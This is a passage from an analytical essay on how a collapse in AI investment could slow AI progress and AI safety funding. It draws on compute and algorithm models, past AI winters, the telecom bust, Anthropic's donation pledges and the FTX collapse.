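Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example where a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run with 100,000 times the compute 4 times as efficient. A developer that couldn't afford larger runs would miss most of that gain. Davidson doubts that this would hold back AI-driven research much, because he thinks companies measure their algorithmic progress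 every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. The missed gains could be larger in a bust that lasted several years.

### What happens if algorithms slow down too

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiments and that new ideas get harder to find. Algorithms can then improve at a steady rate only if computing power for experiments keeps growing. In their model, the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of that computing power, so if growth in computing power halves, growth in efficiency halves too. This adjustment happens within months, or slightly longer in a slowdown.

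One model of AI progress uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Computing power also grew at a steady rate, and in the model these two trends imply that progress is proportional to growth in computing power.

Two trends can rise together for many reasons, so they also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the theory predicts. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families.

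They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years late. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress they need has to happen after the slowdown begins. If larger models bring diminishing returns, as the levelling-off might suggest, even AI that can complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

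These projections describe a company that is still growing, and a bust would be harsher. In the worked example, 1.5-fold growth in computing power is about 27 percent as fast as 4.5-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, three years of progress would take about 11 years.

That is probably too pessimistic. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for human researchers as well as chips, halving growth in computing power cut progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. With the same inputs, and staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, the worked example gives about eight years. Progress has also been faster than their trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. With faster progress, developers would reach more of the goals before any slowdown.

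Another forecast suggests a much shorter delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considered what would happen if companies deliberately moved computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, an unrestricted company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research. They estimate that capping the share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress driven by AI doing AI research, by only about a year.

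Under a cap, unlike in a bust, the companies would keep buying chips and could sell more of their services. But the two forecasts differ largely because Larsen and Dean expect AI to take over AI research soon, while Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out runaway progress without more chips. They say their model would stop working if such progress began.

### What would shorten the delay

AI may already be replacing some of the human work in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that research there had sped up and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed from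 the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. More productive researchers want to run more experiments, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips, and those chips account for some of the speedup. In Tadepalli's formula, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By this formula, if a company halved its research compute but kept the same amount of human and AI labour, progress would slow by about 27 percent. But AI labour needs chips too, so a company short of computing power might lose some AI labour as well as research compute.

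The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour explains the acceleration at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's did about a year later. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training later. If so, a developer that lost its funding couldn't count on AI labour to make up for missing chips.

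Revenue would help AI developers most in a bust caused by a loss of credit, because a developer whose customers keep paying can rent chips without borrowing. OpenAI's sales of about $50 billion a year would buy a lot of computing power even with no new investors. But most of that money already goes towards serving customers and paying staff, and revenue would help little if a fall in revenue had caused the bust.

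Cheap chips would help AI developers more in a revenue-led bust than in a credit-led one. When a cloud company fails, its creditors normally sell its data centres or keep them running. If the price of renting a chip halved, a developer could run as many experiments as before on half the budget. In a credit-led bust, demand for computing power might still exceed supply, so prices might not fall much.

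Governments could also fund AI, but they would struggle to replace private money on this scale. The entire $280 billion CHIPS Act would cover less than 8 percent of the $3.7 trillion that the eight companies are expected to spend from 2026 to 2028. A government could more easily rescue one developer or pay for one military project. China's government could direct state banks and funds to support its AI companies, though US export controls would still limit which chips those companies could buy.

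### Why a recovery could be abrupt

If a bust slows AI progress, companies may catch up quickly afterwards. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how this could happen after a deliberate slowdown. If companies can't train more capable models but keep improving their algorithms, they build up a stock of unused ideas. Unused chips accumulate in the same way. Researchers call this stock an overhang. Once the limit is lifted, a company can use all of it and may return close to its original path.

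A bust could create one too. Suppose developers can't afford to train a larger model for two years, but algorithms still improve fourfold a year and the supply of chips grows 1.5-fold a year. When funding returns, the next model could use algorithms 16 times as efficient and 2.25 times as many chips, together giving it 36 times the effective compute of the last one. At the old rate of 27-fold a year, that is about 13 months of progress in a single model.

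Something similar may have happened at OpenAI this year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's pretraining measure had improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. gw suggested an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw offered this only as a baseline against which to judge other explanations, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the jump is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

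A bust might leave a smaller overhang. Developers that laid off researchers would have fewer saved ideas, and customers might already be using the cheap chips. Jumps from extra computing power are also hard to repeat. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic may have produced one such jump through an unusually large increase in training compute, which brings later progress forward but can't continue at the same rate.

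Outsiders might not recognise a recovery immediately. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. Safety researchers could therefore face much more capable models before they were sure the slowdown had ended.

### A range for each scenario

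A temporary bust delays AI less than a permanent one. In the worked example, if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, AI progress runs at two-thirds of its usual pace during the bust. If the bust lasts two years and progress then returns to its usual pace, later advances arrive about eight months late. If algorithmic improvement instead slows in proportion to computing power, progress runs at 27 percent of its usual pace, and the same bust causes a delay of about a year and a half.

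The ranges below use these two rates for the last three scenarios. Nobody knows how long each kind of bust would last, so the durations are guesses.

| Scenario | Assumed growth in computing power | Delay caused by lack of money |
|---|---|---|
| Repricing | Dips from 4.5-fold to 3.5-fold for up to a year | None to 2 months |
| Credit-led bust | 1.5-fold for 2 to 3 years | 8 months to just over 2 years |
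| Revenue-led bust | 1.5-fold for 3 to 5 years | 1 year to nearly 4 years |
| Capability-led bust | 1.5-fold for 5 to 8 years | Just under 2 years to nearly 6 years |

The shorter delays are more likely if developers can buy cheap chips or build up an overhang. Todd guessed that his timelines would lengthen by a couple of years if AI shares halved. That is near the top of the range for a credit-led bust, but his figure includes both the slowdown itself and what he would learn from the crash.

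A capability-led bust would last longest because investors would have less reason to return, as in past AI winters. Its estimated range covers only the delay from lost funding. Whatever had stopped the models from improving would cause further delay, but anyone who has already lengthened their timelines because of that obstacle would be counting it twice if they added it here.

All the ranges also assume that computing power would otherwise have kept growing 4.5-fold a year, but OpenAI's own projections suggest growth would slow even without a bust. If it were going to slow to 2.5-fold a year anyway, a two-year credit-led bust in which algorithms kept improving would delay AI by about four or five months instead of eight.

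The delay also depends on when transformative AI would have arrived without a bust. If that is 2028, developers would do most of the work with chips they already have or have ordered, so even a severe bust might cause little delay. If it is 2035, the full slowdown would affect them, but they would also have several years after the bust to catch up.

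## What earlier collapses did to AI research and to the internet

How long a bust lasts matters as much as how deep it goes, and three past collapses give some idea of what to expect. Funders lost faith in AI in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. Between 2000 and 2002, investors lost faith in the telecommunications companies that had built much of the internet. Money became scarce each time, but AI research fared very differently from the internet's equipment.

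### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI grants. Researchers at Edinburgh, one of the country's two main centres, also wanted an American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion. According to Lighthill's papers, he spent 39 days on the job and charged £491.40 (Agar, *What is science for?*, 2020).

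The council published his survey early in 1973, with replies from four researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill thought AI research had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, in automating particular tasks, such as reading print, and in modelling the brain on computers. He was much harsher about what he called building robots, by which he meant any machine or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or discussed coloured blocks on a table. Researchers hoped such work would reveal general principles of intelligence. Lighthill thought it had largely failed, and that without it AI was hardly a single field.

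His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by searching has to consider sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With ten choices at each step, looking six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and nine steps ahead means a billion. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search only three steps further.

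Programs overcame this only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Chess programs relied on human judgements about which positions were good, and after 25 years of work they played like experienced club amateurs. Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

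Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the research Lighthill condemned had a clear aim of its own, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that automation or brain modelling could flourish without that research.

The report was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill at the start, and that throughout his career Lighthill had believed the best research stays close to practical problems. He made no costed recommendations, so the council had to decide for itself what to cut. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982, at a meeting that led the government to include AI in its Alvey Programme for computing.

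In a letter that November, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh, because the reorganisation that followed had sidelined Donald Michie, Edinburgh's best-known AI researcher. A month earlier, two reviewers had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests the laboratory had too little of both.

### Why the American money shrank

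The dates of the American cuts do not fit well with the claim in some histories that Lighthill was also to blame for them. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for most American AI research and reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave the money to a few laboratories without formal competition. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

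ARPA's cuts to AI research could have happened without the Lighthill report. They began around 1970, when the thinking machines that researchers had promised failed to appear, according to *AI Evolution* in Technology's Stories. In 1973 Congress, worried about the military's power over universities, barred the agency from funding research with no direct military use. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, also grew frustrated with a speech recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

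*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, questions whether the 1970s were an AI winter. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23 percent a year, far faster than the society as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print.

These figures count members, so they can't show that grants held up. But they suggest that the cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later did much to shape how the field remembers the period. Those laboratories are a better comparison for today's AI companies than the field as a whole, because a handful of developers now do most of the leading work and need a lot of money from a few sources.

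Some of the period's tools outlasted the cuts. Lisp, a programming language John McCarthy devised for AI in the late 1950s, influenced many later languages, including Java. Edinburgh researchers helped develop Prolog, a language based on logic, and in 1977 they produced a fast version for the DEC-10, the computer they had wanted before the report.

### Expert systems and the collapse of 1987

AI's next boom, in expert systems, followed something close to Lighthill's advice. An expert system is a program built from hand-written rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and this test is positive, consider that infection". Programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists. Each system covered a narrow subject, so it avoided much of the combinatorial explosion, and companies found some of the systems useful.

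Governments also invested in AI. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse, using logic programming, which Prolog had made practical. Britain's Alvey Programme and the American Strategic Computing programme were partly responses to it. DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) tells the programme's history. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, its planners imagined a pyramid of technologies. Better chips and computer designs at the bottom would make military applications possible, and these would lead to AI at the top. The applications included a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system, which the Good Science Project covers in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle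 Management*.

In 1984 Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who remembered the 1970s, warned that enthusiasm for AI was out of control. They predicted that pessimism among AI researchers would spread to the press, leading funders to make severe cuts and ending serious research. Todd fears a similar spiral for AI safety. In 1987 an AI industry worth about a billion dollars began to collapse.

Hardware makers were among the first to fail. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, but by 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same job for much less. Expert systems lasted longer, but many were costly to maintain because new rules could clash with old ones. They also failed on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. DARPA cut its AI spending in the same period. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing a computer that could hold a conversation.

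*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises three reasons that the AI researcher James Hendler later gave for this winter. American funding cuts in the 1970s had a delayed effect, because projects already approved ran for another five to ten years. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems once the systems worked, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Computers also became so cheap that the established laboratories lost their advantage.

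The delay probably explains the least, because cuts made in 1973 and 1974 should have had their effect between 1978 and 1984, when AI was recovering and then booming. But Hendler's point about cheap hardware fits the failure of the Lisp machines well. It should also worry lenders who accept today's AI chips as collateral, because the chips can lose their value even while AI remains useful.

### Research during the winters

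Serious AI research continued, so the last step in Schank and Minsky's chain didn't happen. In 1988 Judea Pearl published an influential book on how programs can reason with probabilities. The next year Chris Watkins described Q-learning, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network with a longer memory, which companies later used for translation and speech recognition.

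Today's AI is built on neural networks, an approach most researchers had abandoned around 1970. The expert systems boom did little to advance that approach.

A future winter might be less productive than the one in the 1990s, when a researcher with a salary and an ordinary workstation could test important ideas. Many of today's ideas need large experiments, so a university that hired researchers laid off by an AI company could not necessarily continue their work. A glut of cheap chips would help, though, and academics in 1990 had nothing comparable.

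*AI winter*, an encyclopedia article, dates the two winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93, or about six years each. Another version extends the second to 2000. Two cases are very few, but they make five to eight years a reasonable guess for the length of a capability-led bust. In a 13-year bust, the lack of money alone could delay AI by about four years if progress ran at two-thirds of its usual pace, or by nine and a half years if it ran at 27 percent.

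### What enthusiasts and sceptics got wrong

The enthusiasts were most wrong about dates. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, expected that we would have the "technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in ..." in much less than 25 years. Scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill did much better on timing. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000. He sided with those who thought no general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge would appear in the 20th century, and none did. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". Expert systems, which relied on detailed knowledge, as he had recommended, were selling well at the time.

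But Lighthill was often wrong about methods. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and LeCun's network was reading handwritten digits 17 years later. He thought the combinatorial explosion would cancel out most of the benefit of faster computers. That is true of programs that try every possibility, but programs can also learn which ones to ignore. He was right that chess programs depended on human judgement, but a computer that searched huge numbers of positions still beat the world champion in 1997. He also expected AI to break up into separate specialities, which it largely did until single language models began to translate, program and prove theorems.

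Lighthill's record therefore gives some support to sceptics who say after a crash that general AI won't arrive this decade, but less to those who say that a particular method will never work. Bouchard makes both claims, and the method she considers a dead end is language models.

### The telecom bust

The telecom bust involved far more money than either AI winter, and its technology plainly worked. In 1996 a new US law opened local telephone service to competition, while fibre optics, digital mobile networks and dial-up internet were improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes both the boom that began in 1997 and the bust that began in 2000 to these changes. The changes made the industry's future very hard to forecast, and the forecasts that investors relied on proved badly wrong.

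Worldwide, the industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion, according to Noam (2006). Capital spending fell by half as companies tried to survive. Equipment manufacturing collapsed, and the industry didn't stabilise until 2004.

Some companies had failed even before the crash. Iridium invested about $6 billion in a satellite telephone network, launched it in November 1998, and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Private investors eventually bought the company for $25 million, according to Caslon, an Australian research site. Three of Iridium's rivals also went bankrupt. McLeodUSA, a telephone company once worth more than $5 billion, was in bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005.

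The networks proved useful anyway. O'Trakoun (2025) notes in *Seeing Double* that demand eventually caught up with the excess capacity. A company that bought cables from a bankrupt builder could offer cheap internet access without having to recover what the builder had spent on them.

Noam writes that telecom research "withered" even as the industry's customers kept using more data. LeCun's group had worked through the second AI winter at Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company. In a credit-led bust, AI companies could also cut the research that would have improved their products, even while use of those products kept growing. They would then probably keep the engineers who make existing models cheaper to run and drop some of the more speculative work.

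O'Trakoun compares that boom with this one. In the first two and a half years of the telecom boom, American investment in communications equipment grew by about 37 percent after inflation. Investment in information-processing equipment grew by 23 percent over the equivalent period after late 2022, but this category includes many ordinary computers, so the figure probably understates how fast AI spending grew. Data centre construction nearly tripled over the same period after late 2022, whereas spending on telecom buildings rose only 8 percent at first and surged in 1999, shortly before the crash. If AI companies have overbuilt, they started much earlier in their boom than telecom companies did.

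### Does a crash lead to wider use?

The economist Carlota Perez argues from cases like this that each technological revolution since the late 18th century began with a speculative period, when financiers paid for new infrastructure well before most people could use it. In her account, a crash ended that period, and a longer period followed in which the technology spread through the economy, often under new laws and institutions. The telecom bust fits this pattern well, since broadband and online business spread rapidly in the years after it.

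The main objection is that there have been only about five such revolutions, and historians date them with hindsight. During a crash, nobody can use the theory to tell whether wide use is about to begin. People who lost money on Lisp machines in 1987 would have waited 25 years for AI to spread widely. Defenders can reply that AI belongs to the larger computing revolution, whose crash came in 2000, but then the theory is little help in predicting what would follow a crash in AI shares now.

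Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, try to explain booms and busts with equations. Coefficient Giving supported their work. For each technology, they track supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and the largest demand the market can support (u):

- dx/dt = bz − dx. Investment adds to supply, and existing supply decays.
- dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy. Demand grows towards its limit, but falls as customers get what they wanted.
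- dz/dt = αxy − cz. Sales attract new investment, and old investment fades.
- The limit u rises when demand for related technologies exceeds demand for this one. It rises faster if σ, the rate at which progress spreads between technologies, is higher.

The constants b, c, d and r set the speed of each process, while α measures how strongly sales satisfy demand and attract investment. For a single product with a fixed limit and the chosen constants, the product never takes off if α is below 0.001. Supply and demand stabilise if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and above that their booms and busts repeat indefinitely. Investors respond to strong sales, but the new supply takes time to arrive, and by then many customers already have what they need. Demand falls, then investment falls, and the cycle starts again when demand recovers.

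Roman and Bertolotti then linked ten technologies, each to about five others. With α and σ both at 0.001, the market overshot and then settled. Raising σ to 0.005 caused irregular booms and busts, which generally grew larger until demand fell to zero. In this model, a bust can happen without an outside shock or a failure of the technology, which supports the view that a crash alone is weak evidence about AI progress.

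The model shows only that such a bust is possible. Roman and Bertolotti chose the constants to illustrate the behaviour and didn't estimate them from AI data, so nobody can say which side of the threshold the real industry is on. The model treats all the technologies in the network as identical and leaves out debt, interest rates and share prices. It also ends with demand collapsing, whereas demand kept growing after the telecom bust.

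The paper compares its results with 6.1 million sales of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021. The pattern looks similar, but many models could produce a jagged line. The data also stop in April 2021, before the NFT market's biggest crash.

Their policy advice doesn't fully follow from the equations either. They recommend open standards and sharing knowledge, which help technologies grow for longer in a version of the model without investment. But in the full model, faster spread between technologies can cause the busts they want to prevent. They argue that open standards would also steady the market by making it depend less on a few central companies, but they don't calculate which effect is larger. They also propose that governments fund basic research when private money dries up, which depends less on the model. They conclude that a new AI winter is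 plausible but not inevitable.

### How today differs

| Episode | Who paid | Sales | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s winter | Mostly governments | Very small | Programming languages, methods and trained researchers |
| Late 1980s winter | Governments and companies | An industry of about $1 billion | Methods, and computers that soon lost their value |
| Telecom bust | Shareholders and lenders | Large, but far below forecasts | Networks that stayed useful for decades |
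| AI in late 2026 | Hyperscalers, lenders and shareholders | About $50 billion a year at OpenAI alone | Chips that age quickly, longer-lasting buildings and power supplies, and trained models |

AI developers now have far more paying customers than they had before either winter, so no single funder could end most of the research by withdrawing, as ARPA nearly could. The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be* also points out that the largest companies paying for the boom are profitable, while many technology companies in 1999 were not. But AI has become much more important to the wider economy. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. A sharp cut in AI spending could therefore weaken the economy that AI companies sell to, whereas the AI industry of 1987 was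 too small to have that effect.

AI chips also lose value faster than fibre. Fibre can last 25 years or more, while large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over about five or six. Suppose an asset loses the same amount of value every year, and demand takes four years to recover, roughly as long as the telecom industry took to stabilise. Fibre with a 25-year life would keep 84 percent of its original value, but a chip with a five-year life would keep only 20 percent. Buyers of bankrupt data centres would need to rent out the chips immediately for whatever customers would pay. That would help researchers who could rent them, but only for a few years, after which someone would have to pay for new chips.

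Each of the four scenarios has a partial precedent. A capability-led bust would most resemble the 1970s, when funders decided that researchers had failed to deliver, although Congress had its own reasons to cut funding. It would also resemble the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers.

The makers of Lisp machines are the better guide to a revenue-led bust. They had a working product but lost their market to cheaper machines that did the same job. Developers of the leading AI models could similarly lose their market to openly available models.

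The telecom bust comes closest to a credit-led bust, because companies had borrowed heavily and the technology kept improving. Credit wasn't the only problem, though, because sales far below forecasts helped frighten the lenders. The industry took four years to stabilize after the crash. A credit-led bust in AI seems likely to last two or three years, but that estimate may be too optimistic if AI companies have overbuilt as well as overborrowed, as telecom companies did.

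All of these collapses involved more than a fall in market prices. Nvidia's share price drops in 2018 and 2022 are more useful examples of a fall in prices alone, since AI research continued through both with hardly a pause.

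## Would money for AI safety dry up?

AI progress would probably continue for a year or two after a crash because developers have already ordered so many chips, so safety organisations would have about as much work to do as before. Whether they could afford it depends on a small number of fortunes, most of them made in technology and several tied to AI companies.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is the largest donor. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, or roughly $650 million a year, to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March, implied a total of only about $4 billion, so the larger figure may include money that Coefficient has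 promised but not yet paid. AI safety received only part of either total. Even so, Coefficient acknowledged in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to join in.

Coefficient's biggest funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, had an early stake in Anthropic as well as their Meta shares. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, shared a New York Times report that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money will go to AI safety.

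Transformer's figures put Moskovitz's wealth at about $10 billion, so giving away $650 million a year would take 6.5 percent of it annually. If his fortune halved, the same grants would take 13 percent a year and exhaust it in less than eight years, assuming no investment growth. After an 80 percent fall, it would last about three years. Moskovitz and Tuna would probably cut their grants long before then. These estimates may be too pessimistic, however. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its shares should fall less than those of a company that sells only AI. The wealth estimate may also leave out money the couple have already given to their foundation and the unnamed nonprofit.

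Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has also held a lot of cryptocurrency. Todd expected both AI investments and cryptocurrency to fall in a crash.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer on paper. It held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave OpenAI's last private valuation as $730 billion, which would make a 26 percent stake worth about $190 billion, or less if new investors have since diluted it. The foundation has promised $25 billion, but that money is for curing diseases as well as protecting society from AI's risks. OpenAI's flat sales could also make it hard to sell shares at the $730 billion valuation.

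Government money is less exposed to a fall in AI investment. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. Ministers would have little reason to cut its budget just because Nvidia's shares fell, though a recession might give them one.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

When Todd wrote his warning in 2024, Anthropic was a private company worth less than $20 billion. Its listing has since created a far larger pool of possible donations, though press estimates of the pool's value vary widely because they use different share prices.

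Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026) valued the pledge at $79.4 billion in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, using the price of about $59 a share from the last private funding round. Four weeks later, Pollard valued it at $112 billion, using the listing price of $83.

The share price has swung widely since then. The shares traded as low as $75.61 on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On the morning of 4 December they reached $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*). They closed more than 4 percent up that day, which implies a closing price of about $126. The founders' pledge was therefore worth $102 billion at the November low and about $170 billion at the close on 4 December.

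Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of its own shares, 5 percent of the company's shares in June, into a Public Benefit Fund (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). About half of the staff take part in a donation programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one that long-serving staff pledge to charity and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add $53 billion. Together with the fund, this came to $156 billion at $95 a share, not counting the founders' pledge.

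The table applies the same prices to every commitment. The last two columns show falls from the early December price.

| Commitment | Shares | At $83 (listing) | At $126 (4 December) | After a 50% fall | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion | $85 billion | $34 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $107 billion | $53 billion | $21 billion |
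| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | $31 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion |
| Anthropic's match | about 560 million | $46 billion | $70 billion | $35 billion | $14 billion |

The founders' pledges are the largest commitment and the easiest to break. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They would not need to keep their shares to keep control. According to Sataua, each can give away 98 percent and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share. The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund and hasn't said when the fund will start paying out.

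Many Anthropic staff who want to give can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction lasts up to 180 days from the listing, until mid-May, though it could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of their shares. If AI shares crashed this winter, most of these donors couldn't sell or donate the bulk of their shares before the price fell. Some could have sold earlier, when Anthropic let current and former employees offer up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers.

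Even after staff donate their shares, charities may wait years for the money. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. The law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

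Much of the money may also go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic says its fund could support charities or pay particular groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI. So far it has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. Its $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is closer to AI safety but is political spending. Global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff.

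### What a crash would leave

Donors connected with effective altruism give about $900 million a year across all causes, by a rough estimate from late 2025. AI safety's share is probably a few hundred million. After an 80 percent fall (the last column of the table), the staff pledges and Anthropic's match would still come to $20 billion, far more than these donors give in a year.

If 5 percent of that money went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $500 million a year at $126 a share, $250 million after a 50 percent fall in the share price, and about $100 million after an 80 percent fall.

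The field's existing donors would be poorer too. Suppose AI safety now receives $300 million a year, and $200 million of it comes from donors whose wealth would fall by the same percentage as Anthropic's shares and who would cut their grants in proportion.

| | Existing donors | New money from Anthropic's staff and match | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | $300 million | $500 million | $800 million |
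| 50% fall | $200 million | $250 million | $450 million |
| 80% fall | $140 million | $100 million | $240 million |

On these assumptions, an 80 percent fall would leave the field with only a fifth less money than it has now, but 70 percent less than it would have had without a crash. The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which is a guess. If Anthropic's staff gave nothing to AI safety, an 80 percent fall would cut funding to less than half of today's level.

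So a crash would most harm organisations that had already hired in expectation of the new money. Some funders have begun to spend in anticipation. In July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it might grow a lot and wanted to spend faster.

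The expected new money also affects when smaller donors should give. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that donors should give before Anthropic's money arrives, because an extra dollar helps a charity more when it has little money. The chance of a crash weakens this argument, but giving now can still be better even if a crash is fairly likely. Suppose a charity has $1 million this year, and next year will have $10 million if the money comes but only $500,000 if AI shares crash. If a dollar does twice as much good at a charity with half the money, giving now is better unless the chance of a crash is above about 47 percent. A donor who thinks the new money will mostly go elsewhere has more reason to wait.

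### What happened after FTX

AI safety groups have lost a major donor before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which had AI safety as one of its main priorities. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. On 10 November, as the exchange was failing, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

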